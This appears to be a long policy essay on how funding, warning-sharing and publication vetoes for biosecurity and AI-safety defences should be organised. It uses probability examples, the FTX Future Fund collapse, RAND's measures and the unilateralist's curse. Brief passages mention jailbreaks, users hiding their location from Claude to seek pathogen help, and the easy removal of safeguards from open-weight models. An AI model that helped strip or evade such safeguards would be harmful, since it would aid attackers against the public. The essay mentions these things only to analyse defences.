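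In the table, each premise has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others. Adding more projects that share a premise hardly helps, but adding a second premise helps much more. Ten projects that share one premise would have at most a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with 89% for ten independent projects.

| How the five projects divide among premises | Chance of at least one success |
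|---|---|
| All five share one premise | 46% |
| Three share one, two share another | 59% |
| Two, two and one | 63% |
| Each has its own | 67% |

A second funder with different ideas is therefore valuable even if it is worse at choosing projects. If it chose two of the five projects, each of those could have only about a 6% chance of success, instead of 20%, and the overall chance would still be 46%.

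Spreading the premises helps with best-shot goods, where one success protects everybody. If five successes are worth five times as much as one, it gains nothing on average, because the expected number of successes is one in every row. If a defence has five parts that must all work, a shared premise is better, because the chance that all five succeed is about 0.5%, against 0.03% if they are independent. A detection network whose sensors, software and alarm rules must fit together is therefore a better candidate for one designer than a search for a new kind of vaccine.

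In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson argued for developing several designs at once when the advance sought is large, early tests reveal a lot, and a few prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. The funder can then drop the weaker designs before the expensive stage.

The number of attempts worth funding also depends on whether they share a premise. Suppose a working defence is worth $1 billion and each attempt costs $50 million. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the first adds $200 million in expected value, the second $160 million and the seventh $52 million, so seven are worth funding. If each still has a 20% chance overall but all rely on the same premise, which is 50% likely to be true, the third adds $72 million and the fourth only $43 million, so three are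 enough. A funder who mistook these for independent projects would spend another $200 million on four more attempts and add only $94 million in expected value.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, Operation Warp Speed, shows that a central funder can back several approaches at once. Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, who helped to lead it, wrote in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020) that they wanted two candidates from each of four technologies, so that the programme could survive the failure of any one. By then they had announced six candidates, from three technologies. The government's early deals for these came to about $11 billion.

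| Vaccine | Technology | Early US deals | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | $2.5 billion | Authorised December 2020 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion, due on delivery | Authorised December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | $1.5 billion | Authorised February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | Up to $1.2 billion | Never authorised, but widely used elsewhere |
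| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Up to $2.1 billion | Never authorised |

No messenger RNA vaccine had ever reached the market, while protein vaccines had been in use for decades, so a cautious funder might have put everything into them. Americans would then have waited another 19 months for a vaccine if the first protein vaccine had arrived when it actually did, although the extra money might have shortened the delay.

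The portfolio was less varied than it looks, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to attack the same part of the virus, the spike protein. That turned out to be a good target, but if it had been a poor one, all six would probably have worked badly.

Warp Speed also chose from options that other funders had helped to create. The American military's research agency, DARPA, had supported Moderna's work on messenger RNA since 2013. The German government helped to finance BioNTech, and Pfizer took no American money for development. The programme's success is therefore evidence for central funding late in development, when candidates already exist and the main need is for large trials and factories, but it is much weaker evidence about who should fund early ideas.

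The programme had two other advantages that most defensive work lacks. Trials could show within months whether a vaccine worked, and the government bought doses in advance, so the developers knew they had a user. Someone funding research on the safety of future AI systems may wait years for a result as clear as a vaccine trial's.

### Large grants and small ones

Studies of ordinary science funding mostly support spreading money out. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2020) reviewed 92 papers and found that most of the arguments favoured greater dispersal. Many of the empirical studies also found that results per dollar stayed flat or declined as grants grew.

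Fortin and Currie reached a similar conclusion in *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), which compared the funding and publications of Canadian university researchers. Those with larger grants had somewhat more impact, but less per dollar, and researchers whose funding increased did not predictably do better afterwards.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides evidence on the other side. It compared American biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute chooses a small number of people, funds them for years and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. It is hard to know how much of this came from the money and how much from the institute's patience, which a funder could offer to many people.

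These studies measure publications and citations, which are a poor guide to whether a hospital can withstand an attack on its computers. They also compare grant sizes, while the dispute over an umbrella organisation is mainly about how many decision-makers there should be. One agency can make thousands of small grants, and ten donors can each make a single enormous one. The studies are evidence against the assumption that bigger projects are usually better value, but they do not show how many decision-makers would be best.

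### Where the money is now

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and have already passed $150 million in 2026. Its giving for technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field rose from $168 million to $351 million over the same period, and is on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million to this AI work in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

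The organisation's dominance depends on how broadly the field is defined. Philanthropists probably give about $1 billion a year to biosecurity in the broad sense, with Wellcome and the Gates Foundation the largest donors. By that estimate, Coefficient Giving supplied about 3% of the total in 2024 and, if other donors' giving has not changed much, somewhat over 10% in 2026. Governments spend far more, and the United States alone spent roughly $24 billion in 2023.

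Most philanthropic money for work on pandemics that could kill a large part of humanity seems to come from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these donors. Nobody has precise figures, partly because some spending, such as money for virus detectors, helps defend against both flu and engineered diseases.

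Funding for independent AI safety research is also highly concentrated. In February 2026, Business Today described the British-run Alignment Project as one of the largest dedicated pools for such research, with total support of about $34 million. Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much to AI safety and security in one month.

Much larger sums may come from AI companies and their owners. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds up the charitable commitments connected with Anthropic, which went public in November.

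| Donor | Announced for defensive work | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $150 million for biosecurity so far in 2026; over $1 billion expected for AI safety and security | Over $1 billion directed to all causes in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in resilience grants, which it was finalising in 2026 | A stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion; a $25 billion pledge shared between resilience and medical research |
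| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No grants yet | Shares worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026 |
| Anthropic's employees | No overall figure | About $23 billion in pledged shares and $53 billion in company matching, at $95 a share |
| Anthropic's founders | Recipients undecided | Pledges worth $112 billion at the offer price, not legally binding |

Most of the money in the last column may never go to defensive work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists help for workers displaced by AI as one possible use of its fund, and excludes the company's own safety research from it. Still, 1% of the fund would be $740 million, nearly five times what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026.

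The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some founders' shares may stay locked up until November. Finding good projects also takes staff, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the new donors to look for ambitious bets and measurable impact. That could steer them away from prevention, because nobody can measure how many pandemics it has prevented.

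Adding more large donors might not make judgements more independent. The OpenAI Foundation hired its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, from Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a risk of groupthink and reports a prediction that donors from AI companies will favour charities whose aims match their own interests. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

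### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund became an important donor very quickly but lasted less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed the fund, which opened in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts its actual grants at around $100 million. The fund closed when FTX collapsed in November.

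The fund's staff resigned in an open letter, saying the fund would be unable to honour many of its committed grants (Fortune, 2022). The affected scientific work included pandemic preparedness, diagnostics and coronavirus vaccines, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a news report. Because the same fund supported AI safety and biosecurity, one company's failure disrupted funding for both fields in the same week.

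Groups that had already received money were also at risk, because FTX's administrators could try to recover it for the exchange's creditors. Even a group that had kept a year's spending in reserve could lose that money. The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, decided to return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, later agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

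Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding. Having a second large donor with its own money therefore gave these groups real protection, though those that moved from one donor to the other still depended on a single donor.

Donations from Anthropic's staff should be less likely to be clawed back. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a pathogen-detection project, told Transformer that nobody would reclaim gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But the promised money could still shrink. The estimated value of the company's fund, the staff pledges and the matching fell from $156 billion to $144 billion over a few days in November, as the share price fell from about $95 to $87.64.

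The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on AI valuations too. Coefficient Giving is partly exposed because its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce money from several funders that seem separate. Government budgets and older foundations such as Wellcome would be a better hedge than another donor from the AI industry.

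### Spreading the money and spreading the decisions

Regranting spreads decisions by giving a number of people their own budgets, which they can spend on projects without the donor approving each one. These people can find small or unusual projects that a central office would miss, and they are less likely to share one theory. The Future Fund did this with more than a hundred regranters. When FTX failed, their varied judgement did not protect grantees still waiting for payment, because all the budgets came from the same source.

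A pooled fund can continue if one contributor withdraws, but if its selectors share a mistaken premise, the mistake affects everyone's money. The Alignment Project, for example, takes money from several organisations but has one selection process, which OpenAI says its own contribution does not influence. Coefficient Giving is moving in a similar direction. In 2025, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. This makes it less dependent on one fortune but brings more money under its judgement.

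Only separate funders with separate selectors protect against both kinds of failure, and they are expensive to run. Each needs staff who understand virology or machine learning, and such people are scarce. An applicant may have to write five applications and five different reports. If one funder rejects a project as dangerous, the applicant can take it to another, and a funder may skip checks because it assumes someone else has done them. Regranting has some of the same problems, and regranters are also likely to fund people they already know.

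Some of these costs would fall if funders accepted the same application form, split the cost of technical reviews and told one another about serious safety concerns. Each could still keep its own vote and budget. But reading the same review would make their decisions more alike, and if the reviewer were wrong, five funders might reject a good project for the same reason. They could reduce that risk by sharing the facts in a review but withholding its recommendation until each funder had decided.

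A large funder could also limit how much its grantees depend on it, normally by paying no more than half of a group's budget. The group would then survive the funder's collapse and worry less about displeasing it. This may be useful for an established organisation, but a new one working on an unfashionable threat may have no second donor, and the rule would stop the project from starting. The funder could instead pay the full cost for the first two years and lower its share later, giving the grantee time to find other support.

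## Collecting warnings of misuse and attack

Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its AI model, Claude, for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. An AI company can refuse such users or close their accounts, but it cannot see whether they then go to a competitor or a laboratory supplier. Each of those firms may notice something slightly odd but have no reason to consider it further.

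### Four weak signals

Suppose one person is planning a biological attack for every million ordinary customers, and this person deals with four firms. One AI company's filter blocks a question. Another AI company notices a user disguising their location. A DNA supplier cannot confirm that a customer's laboratory exists, and an equipment dealer gets an urgent first order from an unknown buyer. Suppose also that each sign appears for 90% of attackers and, for innocent reasons, for 2% of other people.

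We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each sign should raise suspicion. The odds that a customer is an attacker start at 1 to 1,000,000. Each sign appears in 90% of attackers and 2% of other people, so it multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. We can multiply by 45 again for each further sign if the signs are independent, meaning that an innocent person who shows one sign is no more likely than other innocent people to show the next, and the same is true among attackers.

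| Signs known | Odds of an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |
| One | 45 to 1,000,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Two | 2,025 to 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Three | 91,125 to 1,000,000 | 8% |
| Four | 4,100,625 to 1,000,000 | 80% |

No firm could act on the warning sign it saw, because 20,000 innocent customers would show the same sign. Someone who received all four reports would have good reason to call the police.

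Real signals are rarely independent. Suppose the customers also include 100 people who test safeguards for a living. They ask forbidden questions, disguise their location and place orders under unfamiliar names, so each sign appears for 90% of them, as it does for attackers. The firms would hardly notice, because the share of innocent customers showing any one sign would rise only from 2% to 2.01%. But about 66 of the testers would show all four signs, and the chance that a customer with all four is an attacker would fall from 80% to 1%. A centre that still multiplied the odds by 45 for each sign would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

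A figure of 1% justifies a phone call but not a police raid. The centre could recover most of its accuracy with a list of legitimate testers. Without one, it would have to use innocent customers' records to learn which signs tend to occur together. Either way, it would need to know a good deal about people who have done nothing wrong.

The calculation also assumes somebody knows the four signs belong to the same person. Firms could all scramble names and e-mail addresses in the same way before sending them, so a centre could match reports without reading the names. But a customer with four e-mail addresses would still look like four people.

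### RAND's nine measures

In August, RAND (2026) published a study of how to prevent AI-enabled biological attacks, in which pooled warnings play a large part. Its researchers considered several kinds of attacker, from individuals with few resources to states. They assessed what each could do at every step from the first idea to a usable weapon, and where different safeguards would slow each one down. The study covers only extreme events, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, as its lead author, Steph Guerra, discusses in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

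| Purpose | Measures | Attackers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for openly available models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources |
| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with few resources |
| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Capable groups that get round the restrictions |
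| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups |

As in the invented example, an attacker who tries different models, suppliers and vendors leaves signs that are ambiguous separately but form a pattern together. The study's summary, in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, concludes that using these signs requires "centralized information-sharing infrastructure that no entity can provide alone". This supports centralising information, but not necessarily decisions. The four reports in the example have to reach one place before anyone can match them, but the DNA supplier could still decide for itself whether to fill the order.

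The conclusion rests on reasoning about how attackers would behave, and there have been very few biological attacks to check it against. It also has a gap, because someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer sends no questions to any AI company. In another RAND publication, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra explains that her team tested several of these models, which anyone can download, and found it cheap and easy to remove their safeguards. In the example, using such a model would remove two of the four signs, and the probability would stop at 1 in 500. The suppliers' reports would then matter more, because an attacker would still have to obtain physical materials.

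Suppliers face a similar problem because a customer can divide an order among them. A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center includes a central screening system, partly run by AI, that would look for such orders.

RAND had worked on the measures at two workshops in Washington with Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems. The first, in January 2026, brought together 22 people, including AI researchers, biotechnology executives and ethicists. They worked in small teams to devise measures and identify how each might fail, according to *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026). At the second, in May, RAND asked 15 experts in biosecurity, health, AI, national security and foreign policy to turn the ideas into plans that set out how to judge success, what resources and organisations each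 plan would need, and what other steps it depended on.

These were useful exercises, but a small group of specialists can agree on a plan that the companies concerned would refuse to join. According to the August study, some safeguards will take years to build and test, and several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. According to RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026), RAND funded the research from its own investment fund and from unrestricted gifts, one of which Coefficient Giving recommended. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

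### Who would send what to whom

Organisations can pool warnings in at least four ways. One is a fusion centre, a government office where staff from several organisations combine their information. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes one for AI threats. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI companies, already runs a private exchange among its members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, is designing a cross-border system. Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) pool warnings about computer security within single industries, such as banking.

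| Design | Who sends what | Who sees it | Main legal obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government fusion centre (proposed) | AI companies send suspicious patterns, risky prompts and test results; intelligence agencies send secret threat reports | Staff with security clearances; companies also get less secret versions | Secrecy rules, export controls, privacy |
| Industry body (operating) | Six AI companies send flaws in safeguards, threats to their models and signs of dangerous capabilities | The same six companies | Competition law, export controls |
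| Cross-border non-profit system (being designed) | Developers and biosecurity experts would send risks and ways to reduce them | Safety experts and researchers in several countries | Conflicting national laws, including on privacy |
| Sector-based centres (operating) | Firms in one industry send signs of attacks on their computers | Other members and, often, the government | Privacy, competition law, liability for what firms disclose |

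Hersman, a researcher at GovAI who used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, notes that AI companies see what users ask their models and intelligence agencies may know which hostile groups are seeking biological weapons, but neither has the other's information. She wants a permanent centre with secure computers and its own cleared staff. It would begin with biology because that field has no established channel for sharing such information.

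The need for security clearances would keep the centre small, because only American citizens could get them, the process is slow, and AI companies employ many foreigners. Hersman would rely on a core of cleared experts and on "tear lines", less secret versions of reports that an agency writes so that it can pass them on. A company might be told to watch for a certain kind of request, but not who is making it or how the agency knows.

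Export control laws restrict the transfer of information that could help someone build a weapon, so a company that discovers its model can produce such information may break the law by telling others. Hersman points out that keeping quiet can be legally safer. She suggests a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from penalties if they report in good faith, and thinks Congress may have to pass it.

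Competition law is easier to deal with. Rivals who exchange information can appear to be fixing prices or dividing up a market, but American regulators said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of computer security information need not raise this concern. Hersman proposes that each company send anonymised data to the centre rather than to its competitors, which would reduce the risk further.

On privacy, she would exclude identifiable user logs, bar the centre from law enforcement, and prevent regulators from punishing companies over the information they send. These protections are sensible for companies and their users, but they weaken the main reason for pooling reports, because a centre that receives patterns without identities will struggle to tell that four reports concern one person. It would be better at spotting a new method of misuse than at finding the individual behind it. Letting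 the centre ask for an identity once several reports seemed to match might recover some of the lost value, though somebody outside the centre would have to approve each request.

The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to reach an information-sharing agreement, which all members had signed by March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what members may exchange: information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A customer who only asks a model worrying questions does not fit neatly into any of these categories, so the exchange may be better suited to fixing models than to tracking suspicious people.

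According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and have used the exchange to develop guidance on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. This is the Forum's own account, and it doesn't give the number of warnings shared or an example of an attack that one stopped. The Forum also planned a trial with companies outside its membership. In June the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer belonged, and a user whom all six members have turned away can still try developers outside the Forum.

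The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new institutions. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asks instead for clear guidance on what competition and export-control law allows, and on whether the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily. Hersman responds that existing bodies lack the secure facilities, cleared staff and legal authority to handle intelligence. The two are mostly talking about different information. The Forum can handle a report of a jailbreak but not an intelligence report about a foreign weapons programme, so Hersman's case for a new body is convincing only for secret material.

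NTI's project is much less developed. It is one of 14 that OpenAI chose from more than 400 applications. The projects share $1 million, about $71,000 each on average, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the projects have six months, with results expected in 2027. NTI will first test whether companies and experts can legally share information about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards across borders, then design a basic system for doing so.

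Hayley Severance of NTI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*, that differing national rules cause confusion about what laboratories may tell one another. She wants people to know the limits before they start talking. A European supplier that sends a customer's name to America must comply with EU data protection law, while an American developer that sends test results to Europe may need an export licence. Hersman thinks a fully joint international body would take too long to negotiate, and favours linking national centres instead, starting with close allies.

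A non-profit may be able to talk to people whom a government centre would exclude. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, have set up a working group on testing AI models' biological capabilities, with experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. But comparing test methods is much less sensitive than naming a suspect, and an intelligence agency seems very unlikely to send its reports to such a group.

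ISACs have the longest record of the four. A bank that detects an attack sends the details to its industry's ISAC, which can remove the bank's name and warn other banks. In the United States, a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law protects firms from some lawsuits and competition claims if they follow its rules, which include removing personal details irrelevant to the threat. But the law covers threats to computers, not suspicious orders for biological materials. It also lapsed for about six weeks during the autumn 2025 government shutdown.

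The American government also plans an ISAC for AI, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as the first to cover a technology rather than an industry. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that the Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse that will work with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. With so many centres, a company may not know where to send a warning, and warnings that together show a pattern may go to different centres. A common format for reports and a duty to pass them on would help, and neither requires merging the centres.

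### Thieves and silence

A database of warnings would be worth stealing because it might contain working methods for defeating AI safeguards, the names of people under suspicion, and a record of what defenders had failed to notice. In January 2024 intruders got into a system where CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken anything, but it had to warn the plants of a possible theft.

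Leaving the warnings with the members may not be safer than storing them centrally. Suppose ten members each hold a tenth of the warnings, and thieves have a 2% chance each year of breaking into each member's store. On average, they would steal 2% of the warnings a year. A central store with better security might halve that figure, but it would attract more capable thieves, and a single break-in would expose every warning and the patterns that no single member could see.

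A centre can limit the damage by storing names apart from methods and deleting old reports. It could instead leave the reports with the members and ask each one whether it has seen a particular customer. That would avoid a large central store, but the members, some of them competitors, would learn from every question whom someone else suspected.

Securing a shared database achieves little if members don't report to it. Companies may hesitate because a report can reveal that their safeguards failed, which may interest regulators, customers and potential litigants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates voluntary sharing, for learning and prevention, from formal reports that a company must make to an authority after an incident. It warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties,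 because a company will probably share less if it expects a voluntary exchange to start a legal process.

In the invented example, unreported signs make an attacker much harder to detect. An attacker shows all four signs 66% of the time. All four reach the centre 43% of the time if each firm passes on nine signs in ten, but only 4% of the time if each passes on half. It is even worse if the centre treats a missing report as an all-clear. Three signs with no report from the fourth firm imply an 8% chance of an attacker, but counting the missing report as an all-clear lowers the estimate to below 1%. A centre therefore needs to know whether a member has looked and found nothing or has not replied.

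Compulsory reporting would fill some of the gaps, but firms might protect themselves by sending everything they had. Meserole warns that important signals can get lost in a growing volume of technical information. Trust may do more, but it is slow to build. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats, produced a plan for reporting AI security incidents in January 2025, after two exercises with companies. Participants told Axios, in *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025), that the plan had taken three and a half years of building trust. Hersman wrote her proposal just after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for over two weeks, and she thinks trust between the two sides is running low. A centre that opened now would probably get thin reports for some time.

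### The CVE funding scare

A warning system can also fail if its funding stops. The best-known case is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives every publicly known software flaw its own number so that a software maker, a hospital and a security company can tell they are discussing the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations around the world can assign numbers, but one American non-profit, MITRE, runs the catalogue with funding from a single agency, CISA.

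In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day, and that a break in service could harm national flaw databases, security products and the protection of critical infrastructure. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and the catalogue kept running. But security teams had learned that a service they used daily depended on a contract with one US agency.

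Alternatives appeared quickly. Some of the catalogue's board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit they had been planning for a year, which would take money from more than one source. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, launched GCVE, a system that keeps existing CVE numbers valid and lets approved organisations issue new ones without waiting for a central office. In May the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database of flaws, which gave Europe another place to look them up. European law had required the database since 2022, so it was not a reaction to the scare.

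With more catalogues, one flaw may again be given several numbers, which is the problem that CVE solved. A hospital may then repair the flaw under one number and waste a day investigating another, or assume that a new flaw is one it has already repaired. GCVE spreads control but reduces this risk by keeping the old numbers as a common reference.

CISA set out its own plan in September 2025. It argued against privatising the catalogue, promised to keep it free and neutral between vendors, and said it was considering other sources of money. The 11-month extension ran out in March 2026, but the catalogue seems to have continued without a gap, with CISA still its sponsor, so the alternatives remain backups rather than replacements. The ISAC that serves American state and local governments, however, lost its CISA funding at the end of September 2025 and began charging its members fees, which small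 towns are least able to pay.

The rescue plans for CVE could be drawn up within weeks because the catalogue is public and anyone can copy it. A centre that held secret reports on suspected attackers would have no public copies, and if its funder withdrew, nobody else could lawfully take over the files. It would need a second host with security-cleared staff and a tested backup before it opened, and enough money in reserve to cover the handover.

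## Deciding who may publish or use dangerous knowledge and models

Suppose ten laboratories separately discover a method that would help vaccine developers a little and attackers a lot. Each laboratory wants to do what is best for the world, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes, and the others cannot undo it.

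When any one of many well-meaning actors can take a harmful step alone, someone probably will. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The problem is the strongest argument for giving a central body a veto over dangerous research and AI models.

### Why well-meaning groups publish too much

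In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step would do more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates V with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly goes ahead with a harmful step, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

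Nobody in the model is selfish, and the actors underestimate V as often as they overestimate it, but the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked and kept it secret, until staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

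A central veto would make publication of a dangerous method less likely, even if the centre's judgement were no better than the laboratories'. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the method, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one would publish is about 40%. If they all also need approval from a centre with the same independent 5% chance of error, the chance of publication falls to 2%. But if three of the laboratories stay outside the scheme, the chance is about 16%, nearly all of it from those three. An umbrella organisation that cannot bind outsiders would therefore get much less from a veto than the 2% figure suggests.

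The same arithmetic counts against giving every member a veto. If ten members can each block a useful release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

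### Remedies that need no central body

The simplest remedy is for the laboratories to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who else has made the discovery, and discussing it may spread the information they are worried about.

A laboratory can also correct for the curse on its own. It should assume that its opinion matters only if every other laboratory has decided against publication, and ask how likely it is to be wrong in that case. Bidders at auctions can reason in a similar way, because the winner is often whoever has most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before someone acts, assuming that the true values of possible actions and the errors in estimating them both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead if the estimate is above 0. With two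 actors the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. In practice, researchers can rarely put a number on the value of publishing something, and they would also have to guess how many others were in the same position.

The third approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as leaving the decision to whichever of the ten laboratories has the tallest director, would cut the chance of a harmful publication from 40% to 5%. A majority vote would do far better, because six of the ten would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million if they judge independently. If the laboratories cannot communicate, each can imagine how such a vote would go and act on the result. This works less well when people overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains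 anyone who knows they are unusually optimistic.

Scientists have sometimes restricted risky research and publication without a permanent authority. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for information that was easy to misuse. Neither arrangement began as a legal requirement. Both involved professional communities whose members depended on one another's good opinion, which may matter much less to AI developers in rival countries.

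National laws do not fully solve the problem either. If each country decides for itself whether to allow a technology, the most optimistic country will probably allow it first, so the curse reappears among governments. Voting has a similar weakness. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on whether to cool the planet artificially, when one intends to do it whatever the result. They also leave open who should vote. Three laboratories might favour a release that would endanger millions of people who had no say in it. A vote among those able to act also leaves out anyone who decided years ago that the research was too dangerous to start.

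Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept them secret. Much scientific progress also came from people who ignored what their contemporaries thought. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may be more likely to remember the unilateral acts that turned out well. They add that the unilateralist's curse may once have usefully offset excessive deference to authority, but that this deference is now weaker, at least in science. This is plausible but hard to test. A central body that could suppress publications could also suppress evidence of its own mistakes, so it should probably have no veto over whistleblowing about itself.

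All these figures assume that the laboratories judge independently. If all ten relied on the same risk assessment, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a harmful publication would be 5% instead of 40%. But a majority vote, the best remedy for the curse, would then be no safer than a single laboratory's decision.

### The cost of blocking good projects

The unilateralist's curse concerns only the harmful work that a veto could prevent, but a veto also stops useful work. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) considers both effects. In its model, reviewers sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones, and the way an organisation arranges its reviewers determines how these errors combine. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and either can approve it. In a "hierarchy", a project needs the first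 reviewer's approval and then the second's.

If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)² when either can approve it (a polyarchy), and p² when both must. The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is never negative. Sah and Stiglitz showed in a 1985 version of the paper that the polyarchy therefore always lets through at least as many good projects, and at least as many bad ones, as a system that requires both approvals.

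Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The last two columns show what happens if the reviewers share one judgement on half of all projects.

| Rule | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Good passed, half shared | Bad passed, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two can approve | 96% | 36% | 88% | 28% |
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
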